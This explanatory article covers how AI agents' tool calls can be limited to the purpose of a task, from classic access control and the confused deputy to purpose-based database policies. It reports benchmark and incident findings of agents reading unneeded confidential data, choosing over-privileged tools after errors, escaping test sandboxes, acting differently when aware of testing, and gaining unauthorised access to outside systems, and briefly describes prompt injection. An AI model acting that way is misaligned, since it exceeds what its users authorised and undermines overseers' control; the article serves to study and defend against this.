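# Binding an AI agent's tool use to the purpose of its task

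## Why is a valid credential not enough?

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines which people and programs may do what with which data. For most of its history, those programs followed steps a programmer had written in advance. An AI agent, now usually built on a large language model, instead takes a goal in ordinary language and pursues it by choosing and making tool calls. A tool call is a request to an outside program, such as to read a file, query a database or send an email. To make these calls, the agent needs credentials, which are tokens, keys or accounts that prove to a service that the holder may use it. Those credentials often permit far more than the task requires, and researchers have begun to look for ways to limit an agent's use of them to the purpose of the task.

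Suppose a company's AI assistant has credentials for its contacts, customer records and staff mailboxes, and a salesperson asks it to draft a follow-up email to a customer. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an agent can handle such a request. It can write the draft from the contact record that came with the request, or it can also query private customer history and search a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. The second case involves no attacker or stolen password. The services return the data because the credentials are valid, even though the salesperson never asked the assistant to search a manager's mail.

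### What the service checks

A service that receives a call must establish who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may do what the call requests (authorization). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating the two as the same, because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request. Authorization is usually based on a role, a set of attributes or a scope.

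Under role-based access control, an administrator gives each user a role, such as manager or analyst, and attaches privileges to the role. When a caller makes a request, the system looks up the caller's role and the operations that role permits. Attribute-based access control is more general because it treats a role as one of many attributes. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a method in which the system checks attributes of the caller, attributes of the object and conditions such as time or location against a written policy on the requested operation. The guide's example is a rule that lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients.

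Scopes are part of OAuth, a standard that lets one application access a user's data in another without the user's password. OAuth is the main way to authorize agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. Once the owner approves, the printing service receives an access token, a string that represents a specific scope and duration of access. The scope is a list of words that the issuing server defines, and each word adds a range of access.

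For the office assistant, these might be the role "sales support", a rule that sales support may read the sales department's records and mailboxes during working hours, and a token whose scope includes reading mail. All three allow the search of the manager's mailbox, and none depends on the reason for it. Similarly, a cardiology nurse who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity satisfies the same rule as one who is treating him.

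Attributes are flexible enough to include a purpose. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, grant that existing mechanisms can enforce a limit tied to a request once somebody has expressed it, but say these mechanisms lack a step that derives the limit from what the user has just asked for. Finer scopes do not supply that step. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope can allow an agent to make transfers but cannot limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. A later extension of OAuth lets a scope carry such values, but then every call needs its own scope, and the user has to confirm each step again. A general ceiling does not help much either, because under a $500 limit, an agent told to pay $100 could still pay $499.

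### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege holds that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job, which limits the damage from both accidents and attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) credits Saltzer and Schroeder with formalising the principle in 1975, and describes two ways companies now apply it to long-lived credentials. Just-in-time access grants a credential for a limited period after a person or workflow approves the request. Cloud workload identity limits what a given piece of software may do. These methods set permissions by session and by identity respectively, and neither derives them from the content of the task.

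A second classic problem arises when programs act for others. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept statistics on its own use, so the staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information with debugging output.

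Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the licence and the user, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. The staff first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications needed more than two sources. Hardy favoured using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorize the holder to write to it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file before the compiler could write to it on the user's behalf, and the user did not have one.

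Both ideas are harder to apply to agents, for two reasons. The first is that an agent uses a single set of credentials for many tasks. It may need broad access, since an assistant that drafts an email may later have to search several mailboxes for a lost invoice. If "the job" in the principle of least privilege means everything the assistant will ever do, its broad credentials comply with the principle, but they look excessive if the job is only to draft that one email. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) therefore argues that an agent's least privilege changes with the task.

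The other reason is that the agent chooses its calls at run time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) observes that conventional software fixes the sequence of possible calls in its code, whereas an agent assembles its sequence as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has read. Different sequences can reach the same goal but touch different data. At Tymshare, a programmer could in principle have gone through the compiler and attached the right authority to each write, because the code contained a limited number of them. Nobody can do this for calls that do not yet exist. Capabilities do not solve the problem either. If the office assistant holds a capability for the manager's mailbox, it can explicitly designate that mailbox and search it even if its task does not require it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture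 for AI Agents* concludes that scope must be decided outside the agent, since older capability systems trusted the holder to protect its own credentials and to narrow them when passing them on.

Official guidance has not caught up. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, put to the public the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. They also asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. By November 2026 the institute had released a summary of the replies, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still listed it as soliciting comments. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the page's term for AI.)

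### Three ways for permitted access to go wrong

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that is meant to steer its actions. For example, the customer's last message might contain an instruction to forward the whole customer list to an outside address. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a form of the confused deputy problem, because the instruction comes from someone with no authority over the company's records but the assistant carries it out with the user's authority. Such instructions can also arrive in web pages, attachments and even tool descriptions.

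The assistant can misuse a valid credential by mistake, without an attacker's involvement. It may open the file of another customer with the same surname, or ask the database for all records when it needs only one. Zhu and Wang list wrong tools, overbroad requests and unsafe retries as errors of this kind.

Overreach is using access beyond what the task authorises, again with no attacker involved. The standard example is the assistant's search of the manager's mailbox. Unlike an error, the search may succeed and improve the draft, so we should not expect more accurate models to avoid overreach. In a benchmark designed to offer such shortcuts, Cao and colleagues found that the most capable models took them in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Overreach also differs from having excessive credentials, because the assistant's credentials are broad whether or not it opens the mailbox.

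An agent can also overreach at the end of a task. The salesperson asked for a draft. Once it is ready, sending it may look like the natural next step, and the credentials may well allow it. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of cooperating agents, adopts the principle that finishing the preparatory work does not authorise an agent to send, publish, approve or pay.

The three causes need different fixes. A filter that detects planted instructions will not stop an agent from searching a mailbox on its own initiative, and a model that never overreaches might still follow a well-made injection. But the mail server cannot distinguish the three, because each time it receives a valid token and a well-formed request. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the common element as actions that are individually permitted but unrelated, or contrary, to the task the user delegated. It calls these failures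 of authorization, which remain possible however well the model resists injection, because the structure of authority allows them. This is the main argument for limiting the access itself, since the reason for an attempt matters much less if the assistant cannot open the manager's mailbox during this task.

### Narrower, never wider

The basic proposal is to place a second, temporary limit inside the first. Call everything the agent's credentials allow, whatever the task, its static permissions. For the length of one task the agent works under a policy that may remove some of these permissions but can add none. Zhu and Wang write the condition as

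$$P_{\text{session}}(u) \preceq P_{\text{static}}(a)$$

where $u$ is the user's request, $a$ is the application through which the agent acts, and $\preceq$ means "no more permissive than". In one of their examples the user asks for a summary of recent records. The application may both read and export records, but the policy for this request covers only reading, so the system hides the export tool and refuses a call to it. For the follow-up email, such a policy could allow the assistant to read one contact record and save one draft. Mailbox searches and sending would be off for the duration.

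The interpreter of a request is often a language model and may misread it. The ban on widening permissions means that a misreading can at most leave the agent with the static permissions it already had. A salesperson who writes "use whatever you need" gives the assistant no access that the company has withheld. If a task requires more access, someone with the power to change the static permissions has to do so.

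This guarantee is weaker than it may look, because its condition is met even when the policy for the task removes none of the static permissions. Zhu and Wang state that a policy within the static permissions can still exceed what the user asked for, and that whether it fits the request depends on how well the system has interpreted the words and the effects of each call. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime system for agents that makes the same distinction. A capability determines whether a program may request an operation, a separate document determines which effects fall within the task, and a call needs both. The remaining problem is how to specify those effects, for which researchers have proposed short-lived policies derived from the request, here called task certificates.

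### Permitted, useful, necessary, appropriate

Filling it in requires a standard for what the task covers, and discussions of the subject slide easily between four of them. A call is permitted if the static permissions allow it. It serves the purpose if it helps to bring about what the user asked for. It is necessary if the task cannot be done acceptably without it, and appropriate if the resulting use of information fits the norms of the setting the information comes from. The office assistant can produce almost any combination:

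| Call by the assistant | Permitted | Serves the purpose | Necessary | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft addressed to the customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the customer's past orders | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Search the manager's mailbox for the customer's name | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Export the whole customer list | Yes | No | No | No |
| Open a confidential message that holds the only record of what the customer was promised | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Doubtful |
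| Fetch the customer's address from a system the credentials do not cover, when no other source has it | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |

A rule based on purpose alone would wrongly allow the mailbox search in the third row. The search does serve the purpose, so an agent might run it. Zhou and Zhang discuss a system that checks whether each step contributes to the user's task. They point out that such a check measures relevance, and that relevance alone does not authorise a step. European data protection law also separates purpose from necessity. Purpose limitation restricts what an organisation may use personal data for, and data minimisation restricts how much it may use even for a legitimate purpose. Cao and colleagues label violations of the two separately, and they build each test task around an extra action that is useful but unnecessary.

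What a task requires is hard to define because it depends on the plan and on how good the result has to be. The assistant needs only the contact record to write a polite reminder, but it also needs the customer's last complaint if the salesperson expects the letter to address it. The assistant can't tell from the request "draft a follow-up email" which is wanted, so a strict reading of what is necessary will sometimes produce a useless draft.

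Opening a message can be necessary for a task and still not be appropriate. Suppose the manager recorded the promised discount only in a confidential message. The assistant may then be unable to write the letter properly without that message, but its confidentiality still counts against opening it, so it would be sensible for the assistant to go back and ask.

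## Do agents go beyond the task when nobody attacks them?

Most of the evidence comes from simulated workplaces, where researchers can give an agent more access than its task requires and record every call it makes. The test closest to the office assistant's situation is the Authorization Drift Benchmark, which Cao and colleagues published in November 2026. Its 648 tasks cover seven areas of work. Each task can be completed by a permitted route that takes some effort, but there is also an unauthorised shortcut that looks useful.

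In one task, a user wants a summary of the third-quarter financial report for the marketing team. The agent only needs to read the report and email the summary, and one model did just that. But the material also mentions an upcoming board meeting about the marketing budget, and the agent has a tool that opens the confidential board minutes. A second model opened them and sent a summary that included the next quarter's budget plans. The other tasks contain similar cues, which are designed to tempt the agent but are not prompt injection because they give no instructions.

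### Useful but unauthorised

Cao and colleagues describe what an agent may do for a given request as a boundary with four parts:

$$B = (D, T, S, H)$$

Here $D$ is the data the agent may read, $T$ the tools it may use, $S$ the scope of the task and $H$ the period over which it may act. A run counts as overreach if at least one call falls outside the boundary. For the follow-up email, searching the manager's mailbox would be data overreach, and opening an administrator's console to correct the customer's record would be tool overreach. Sending the draft would exceed the scope, and checking the inbox every morning for a reply would exceed the period.

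The researchers tested 13 models in 25,207 runs. Six of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five from the Qwen family, completed at least 90 per cent of the tasks. The drift rate is the share of runs with any overreach, and the range of 0.43 to 0.61 given earlier is for these six models. Little of this overreach is due to chance, because for the three models with the highest rates, a task that led to overreach once did so in about 85 per cent of attempts.

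Data overreach was the most common kind of drift for every model. It tended to happen in the first half of a run, while the agent was gathering context, whereas agents exceeded the scope or the time mostly in the second half. The "productivity and workspace" tasks, which most resemble the office assistant's, had the highest drift rate of any category, at 0.495 across all models, though there are only 38 of them.

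There is weak evidence that agents make these calls to be helpful rather than by mistake. Cao and colleagues had three language models review 600 runs with overreach, and the majority verdict was that the first violation served the task in 97 per cent of them. However, the reviewers' agreement was barely better than chance as measured by Fleiss' kappa (0.045), partly because nearly all the labels were the same.

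### Restraint or inability

A model that struggles to use its tools will rarely overreach, and its low drift rate says nothing about its restraint. Cao and colleagues therefore also calculate how often a model succeeds in the runs where it stays within the boundary:

$$\text{CCSR} = \frac{\text{share of all runs that succeed without overreach}}{1 - \text{drift rate}}$$

The compliance-conditional success rate (CCSR) is the share of runs that succeeded among those that stayed within the task's boundary. Llama-4-Maverick had the lowest drift rate, 0.029, but its CCSR was only 0.26, so it usually failed even when it stayed within the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a CCSR of 0.93 but went outside the boundary in 57 per cent of runs. The mid-sized Ministral-3-14B had the most successes without overreach, in 63 per cent of all runs, compared with 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

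When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B worked under a framework that separates planning from execution, its drift rate fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but its CCSR also fell, from 0.94 to 0.23. Much of the apparent gain in safety therefore came with a loss of ability.

Some tasks may be impossible to complete without overreaching. To check, Cao and colleagues looked at up to 32 runs per task by eight models. Of the 644 tasks they could analyse, 86.18 per cent had at least one success without overreach. Of the rest, no model completed 54, and models completed the other 35, about 5 per cent of the total, only by overreaching.

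A human check was less reassuring. One annotator examined 20 of the tasks and judged the intended permitted route workable in 14 (70 per cent). The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because an agent can find a permitted route other than the one the designers wrote down, but some of the tasks are clearly flawed. The annotator also found fault with the success criteria in six of the 20.

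Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and built it from tasks that tempt agents to take shortcuts, so its drift rates don't estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary work. A task passed the automatic check only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. About half of the tasks went to human review because they kept failing that check or a second one on completion. The two models used for the trial runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B, have the highest drift rates in their families, perhaps partly because their runs were used to select the tasks. Another Qwen model judges whether a run succeeded, while a fixed rule detects overreach by comparing each call with a list of known violations. This rule will miss any shortcut the designers did not foresee.

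### Reaching for the more powerful tool

An agent can also overreach while carrying out a step the user asked for. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 scenarios, each with six tools that could all do the job. In one, the user asks to change an employee's reporting manager. Three of the tools make the change through the personnel department's normal process, with its checks and audit log. The other three have far more authority. One writes straight to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory.

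The choice of a tool $t$ is over-privileged if

$$p(t) > \min_{u \in U} p(u)$$

where $p$ is a tool's level of privilege and $U$ is the set of tools that would suffice and that the agent has not yet ruled out. In other words, something less powerful would still have worked. To add some friction, the first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The small Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Such choices were much more common after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a powerful tool in 13 after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

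In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They also tried a version without errors on two small Qwen models, and the rate of over-privileged choice fell from about 60 per cent to between 6 and 8 per cent. At least for these models, most over-privileged choices are a reaction to errors.

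The rerun also shows that the headline measure leaves a lot out. It does not count the use of a powerful tool once the agent has tried all three ordinary ones, although a second attempt at any of those would have worked. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18 per cent of scenarios by this measure, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was just 1.5 per cent, but it completed only 19.9 per cent of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. An agent can therefore get a low rate by giving up early, though this is tolerable in an office assistant, since the user can tell it to try again.

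General safety training does not solve this. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent in one and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent in the other. Refusing harmful requests is a different skill from using only the privileges a legitimate task needs. Training aimed at privilege itself worked better, lowering the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27 per cent.

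Simpler measures also help. Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its level of privilege and told the agent to prefer the lowest. On Qwen3.5-397B, this reduced how often it chose over-privileged tools from 38.4 to 2.9 per cent, and raised the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent. That was the largest gain of any model, but almost half of the tasks were still either unfinished or done with more authority than they needed.

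### Developers' own tests

Developers have begun to run similar tests before release. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a test from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Siren gives the model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something helpful outside it, such as a file or a credential. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, says Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios, and that the instructions may stress urgency but never tell or allow the model to leave the sandbox.

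The test distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is found there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, reports a rate of unauthorised use of 25.8 per cent for Claude Mythos 5 and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for the latest models. The latest models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Anthropic could reduce the rate of reaching outside by 68 to 96 per cent by describing the sandbox in the model's instructions and telling the model to stop and report when it lacked access.

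*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that Anthropic had already reported that Mythos 5.2 was less prone to leave the sandbox when it released the model on 9 November. According to 杨, the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, had a rate of unauthorised use of 12.7 per cent in Siren, about half that of Mythos 5.

These are not rates for real work, and the model's awareness of being tested may also have lowered them by making it more careful. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a separate audit of Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic looked at the model's internal states. In 43 per cent of transcripts, awareness of being in a test appeared to shape something the model did, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness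 changes the model's behaviour.

Some overreach has had effects outside a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British government test of hacking ability with internet access enabled. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during tests that a partner had connected to the internet by mistake. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for break-ins, but less reassuring about overreach into a mailbox that the agent can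 open with a valid credential.

### Does overreach grow with capability?

The two benchmarks seem to give opposite answers, even for the same models:

| Model | Tasks completed (Cao and colleagues) | Runs with overreach (Cao and colleagues) | Over-privileged choice (Yang and colleagues) | Over-privileged choice (Parkinson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
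| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 33.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 12.4% | 55.9% | 12.9% |

Llama's two results for over-privileged choice differ too much to support much of a conclusion. Claude's two results are consistent with each other, yet Claude ranks among the worst models on the first benchmark and is the best on the second.

The likely explanation is that the tests differ in how hard it is to overreach and how justified it looks. In the tool-choice scenarios, every tool is one call away, so a weak model can overreach as easily as a strong one. The powerful tools also have names and descriptions that amount to warnings, and they achieve nothing that the ordinary ones can't. To overreach in the drift benchmark, an agent must notice a cue, connect it to a tool and see how the result would improve its work, which weak models often fail to do. Overreaching there also tends to look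 like diligence, as when an agent reads one more relevant document. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results fit this explanation, since it overreached on data in 54 per cent of the drift benchmark's tasks but on tools in only 19 per cent.

Even within the drift benchmark, capability explains less of the drift than the raw correlation implies. Across the 13 models, those that complete more tasks also tend to drift more (a correlation of 0.86). But when Cao and colleagues control for model family and area of work, a successful run is hardly more likely to contain overreach than a failed one (odds ratio 1.02, statistically indistinguishable from no effect). Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B complete almost the same share of tasks, but their drift rates differ by 17 percentage points.

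Anthropic's results support this, because unauthorised use fell sharply from Mythos 5 to the more capable Mythos 5.2. According to 杨's report, the company does not fully know why, but suspects that training on respecting boundaries contributed. So capability probably determines how many shortcuts an agent can find, and training strongly influences how many of them it takes.

It is unclear whether this progress extends to the office assistant. Cao and colleagues tested no Claude model newer than Sonnet 4.6. Also, a sandbox has a clear boundary that a model can learn to stay within, but nothing marks the manager's mailbox as off limits, so the assistant would first have to work out what the salesperson had authorised.

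## Can a purpose be written as a label or a workflow?

One way to put the manager's mailbox off limits during a task is to record in advance what each piece of data is for and compare that with the reason for each access. This requires a purpose specification, which states in words or in a formal language what people or programs may use their access for. Database researchers were working on such specifications two decades before companies had AI agents. They first attached single words to records and later described whole procedures.

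### Purposes stored with the data

Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002), in *Hippocratic Databases*, proposed that a database should store, with each record, the purposes its subject has agreed to. In the paper's example of an online bookseller, a customer named Alice agrees only to "purchase", while another named Bob also agrees to "registration" and "recommendations". The bookseller's privacy officer writes a policy that lists, for each purpose, which staff or programs may read which fields and how long the bookseller keeps them.

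Anyone who queries the database must tag the query with a purpose. The system refuses the query unless the policy lets that user read the requested fields for that purpose. It also hides every record that isn't labeled with the purpose, so a query tagged "recommendations" returns Bob's books but not Alice's.

Agrawal and colleagues also describe an abuse that these checks miss. Mallory, a dishonest employee in customer service, cannot read credit card numbers under the tag "purchase", because the policy reserves them for the program that charges the cards. But customer service needs email addresses to answer questions about orders, so Mallory can use the same tag to collect the address of every registered customer. The researchers propose a detector that compares each query with the same user's earlier queries for the same purpose. It would flag Mallory if customer service normally looks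 up only open orders, and fewer than 1,000 records a day. The detector might catch a bulk theft, but a single improper look-up would probably pass as normal.

Labels can also be too coarse. If Bob accepts sales calls on his home number but not his office number, a single "telemarketing" label on his record exposes both numbers. The company can split the label in two, but it has to notice the problem first.

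### A tree of purposes

Splitting labels soon produces a long list of overlapping purposes. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) instead arranges purposes in a tree, where each purpose is a special case of the one above it. Every data item carries a set $A$ of allowed purposes and a set $F$ of prohibited ones. The allowed set is an only-for rule, so access may serve only the purposes in $A$. The prohibited set is a not-for rule, so access may not serve any purpose in $F$, whatever else it serves.

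A declared purpose $p$ passes the check if

$$p \in A^{\downarrow} \quad \text{and} \quad p \notin F^{\updownarrow}$$

Here $A^{\downarrow}$ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree, and $F^{\updownarrow}$ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them.

Suppose the office assistant's company has a purpose tree with "general" at the top and "customer contact" and "staff management" below it. Customer contact divides into "follow-up" and "promotion". A customer is happy to hear about her orders but doesn't want advertising, so her record allows customer contact and prohibits promotion. Then $A^{\downarrow}$ is {customer contact, follow-up, promotion} and $F^{\updownarrow}$ is {promotion, customer contact, general}.

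| Purpose the assistant declares | In $A^{\downarrow}$ | In $F^{\updownarrow}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | Yes | No | Access |
| Promotion | Yes | Yes | Refusal |
| Customer contact | Yes | Yes | Refusal |
| Staff management | No | No | Refusal |

The system rejects "customer contact" even though the record lists it as allowed, because that purpose would also cover promotion. The assistant has to name the narrower purpose.

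If the manager's mailbox is labelled only for staff management, the same check stops the assistant from searching it for a follow-up email. But the mailbox also holds messages about customers, and the assistant may later need to search it for a lost invoice. The company would then have to add "invoice queries" to the label. It could label individual messages instead, since Byun and colleagues allow labels at any level and let items inherit the labels of whatever contains them. This gives tighter control, but somebody has to decide what each message is for.

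### Roles that carry purposes

The check is only as reliable as the declared purpose. Byun and colleagues require users to state their purpose, and the system accepts it only if the user's role is authorized for it. Ordinary roles are often too broad for this, so Byun and colleagues add conditions. For example, the purpose "service updates" might be open only to marketing staff whose job is to send updates, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. Kabir, Wang and Bertino (2011), in *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles*, go further by attaching conditions to the purposes themselves and checking those conditions against the user's current attributes and context. These purpose-aware roles determine which purposes a user may claim.

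A role can't establish which of those purposes the user is pursuing. The office assistant's role would include both follow-up and invoice queries, because it does both jobs. While drafting the email, it could declare "invoice queries", even through carelessness, and the system would let it search the mailbox. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, object to self-declared purposes because a malicious user can lie, and to purposes based on roles because people in the same role may be doing different things.

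Even an honest declaration leaves a lot open. In the example of De Masellis and colleagues, a company that collects email addresses for "communication" can use them for both billing and marketing, though most customers have only billing in mind. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, make the problem precise. Let $L$ be the set of actions that a label covers. If we leave out the changing state of the system, the behaviour that the label permits is

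$$L^{*} = \text{all finite sequences of actions from } L$$

The user may take these actions in any order and as often as he likes, so a label captures a purpose exactly only if every such sequence serves that purpose. Some sequences plainly don't serve Mallory's. Tschantz and colleagues note that roles can overcome this problem if they change with the state of the system, because what a user may do then depends on what has already happened. But such roles are in effect an indirect way of writing a procedure.

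### Purpose as a procedure

A workflow is a set of tasks with rules about their order. Jafari (2013), in *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies*, argues that earlier research had mostly treated purposes as "opaque labels", which people could misinterpret accidentally or deliberately. Jafari instead defines purposes formally in terms of an organisation's workflows and uses a monitor to enforce them. Under this definition, an access serves a purpose because of its place among the other steps, and the meaning of the purpose depends on whoever designs the workflow. Tschantz and colleagues object that an earlier version of this approach offered no formal method for deciding which workflows belong to a purpose.

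In *Purpose Control*, Petković, Prandi and Zannone apply the idea to a hospital. A request for a patient's record must name a task and a case (one run of a procedure), and the system checks that the task belongs to a procedure for which the policy allows access. This check doesn't stop a cardiologist from opening a record for treatment and then using it to recruit for a clinical trial, even if the patient has refused research use of her data.

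Petković and colleagues therefore have a program replay the log afterwards against the hospital's model of treatment, in which a general practitioner examines the patient and may refer her to a cardiologist, who orders tests and makes a diagnosis. If the recorded steps are not a valid run of that procedure, the program reports an infringement. It follows the log step by step because it can't list every valid run of a procedure that can repeat tests, as there are infinitely many. Staff at the Geneva University Hospitals opened more than 20,000 records a day, too many to check by hand. However, a replay can only detect misuse that leaves a trace in the log.

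Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt, in *On Purpose and by Necessity*, treat each business process as a purpose to audit a whole company under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law. Their example is an online retailer with four processes, which are registration, purchase, mass marketing and targeted marketing. The company lists which data each process collects and uses. A program can use this list to write the statements customers must consent to, such as "we use your order history for targeted marketing". It can also find data that the company collects but never uses, and work out when to delete a customer's profile because no process that needs it can start again.

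The list has to match what the company's software does. If it omits a use, customers haven't consented to it, and if it includes one that never happens, the company is asking for more consent than it needs. Even an accurate list doesn't establish which data a process needs. Basin and colleagues call necessity "a slippery concept" and ask whether a shop really needs a card number when it could send an invoice.

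A program also can't reliably tell what a message is for. The retailer's mass-marketing tool could send an advertisement, a notice about late deliveries or political propaganda, so Basin and colleagues add a step in which an employee approves the text. The office assistant's task already has such a step, as long as the assistant only drafts the message and the salesperson sends it.

### A formula that looks ahead

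De Masellis and colleagues check the workflow during the task. They write it as a formula in temporal logic, which has operators for the order of events. A formula for the follow-up email could be

$$(\neg\,\text{save}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{read}) \;\wedge\; \Diamond\,\text{save} \;\wedge\; \Box\,\neg\,\text{search}$$

where "read" means reading the contact record, "save" means saving a draft and "search" means searching the manager's mailbox. The formula requires that the assistant not save a draft until it has read the record ($\mathcal{U}$), that it save one eventually ($\Diamond$), and that it never search the mailbox ($\Box\,\neg$). If the mailbox search is one of the tasks available, the designer has to exclude it explicitly, because the formula allows any sequence that it does not rule out.

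A monitor receives each request $r$ and considers it together with the sequence $\sigma$ of requests it has already granted:

$$\text{grant } r \iff \text{some continuation } \sigma' \text{ makes } \sigma, r, \sigma' \text{ satisfy the formula}$$

If the assistant first asks to read the contact record, the monitor allows it, because the assistant can still save a draft afterwards. The monitor blocks a request to save a draft first, because no later step could correct the order, and it blocks the mailbox search at any point.

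The monitor also checks whether the task can be finished. In the paper's example, a job agency requires one employee to interview a student and a different one to look for suitable jobs. If Bob is the only employee with the necessary permissions, the monitor refuses his request to hold the interview, so he never sees the student's data for a purpose the agency cannot achieve. But the monitor checks only that the purpose is still achievable, so it would not stop the assistant from reading the contact record and then never writing the draft. The method can also be slow, because the time per request may grow exponentially with the size of the formula and the number of constraints on who does what.

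All of these approaches need somebody to write the procedure before the task begins. That is reasonable for a hospital referral, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Suppose the contact record mentions an unresolved complaint, and the assistant looks it up so that the email can address it. The lookup is sensible, but it violates the workflow if the designer did not foresee it. The designer could add a step called "gather background" that the assistant may repeat any number of times, but that step would be a label again, with the same weaknesses. To avoid this, one can write a new policy for each request, or define purpose by the actor's planning rather than a fixed list of steps.

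### Where labels are enough

One advantage of labels is that they need little storage or computation. Agrawal and colleagues note that with fewer than 32 purposes, a system can store a record's purposes as the bits of a single computer word and compare them with the query's purpose in one elementary operation.

*Limiting Disclosure in Hippocratic Databases* (LeFevre, Agrawal and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that rewrites each query so that the database withholds forbidden values, down to single cells. For example, a hospital could give a charity a patient's email address but not her phone number. The researchers tested the system on artificial tables of up to 15 million records. Even when every record could be disclosed, so that the checks removed nothing, they added little overhead. When only 1 or 10 per cent of the records could be disclosed, the rewritten queries ran considerably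 faster than the originals, because the database could skip the rest.

Labels also apply before data is released, whereas replaying a log finds misuse only afterwards. The timing matters even within a single query. LeFevre and colleagues describe an application that retrieves all patients with hepatitis and then blanks out the diagnosis of anyone who wants it kept private. If Bob is one of those patients, his name on the list still reveals that he has hepatitis. He would not be on the list if the database applied the privacy rule before selecting the patients.

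Simple labels may be all an organisation needs for routine work. Tschantz and colleagues accept that such labels suit a hospital that lets physicians open any record to avoid delaying emergency treatment, but not the later audits for abuse of that access.

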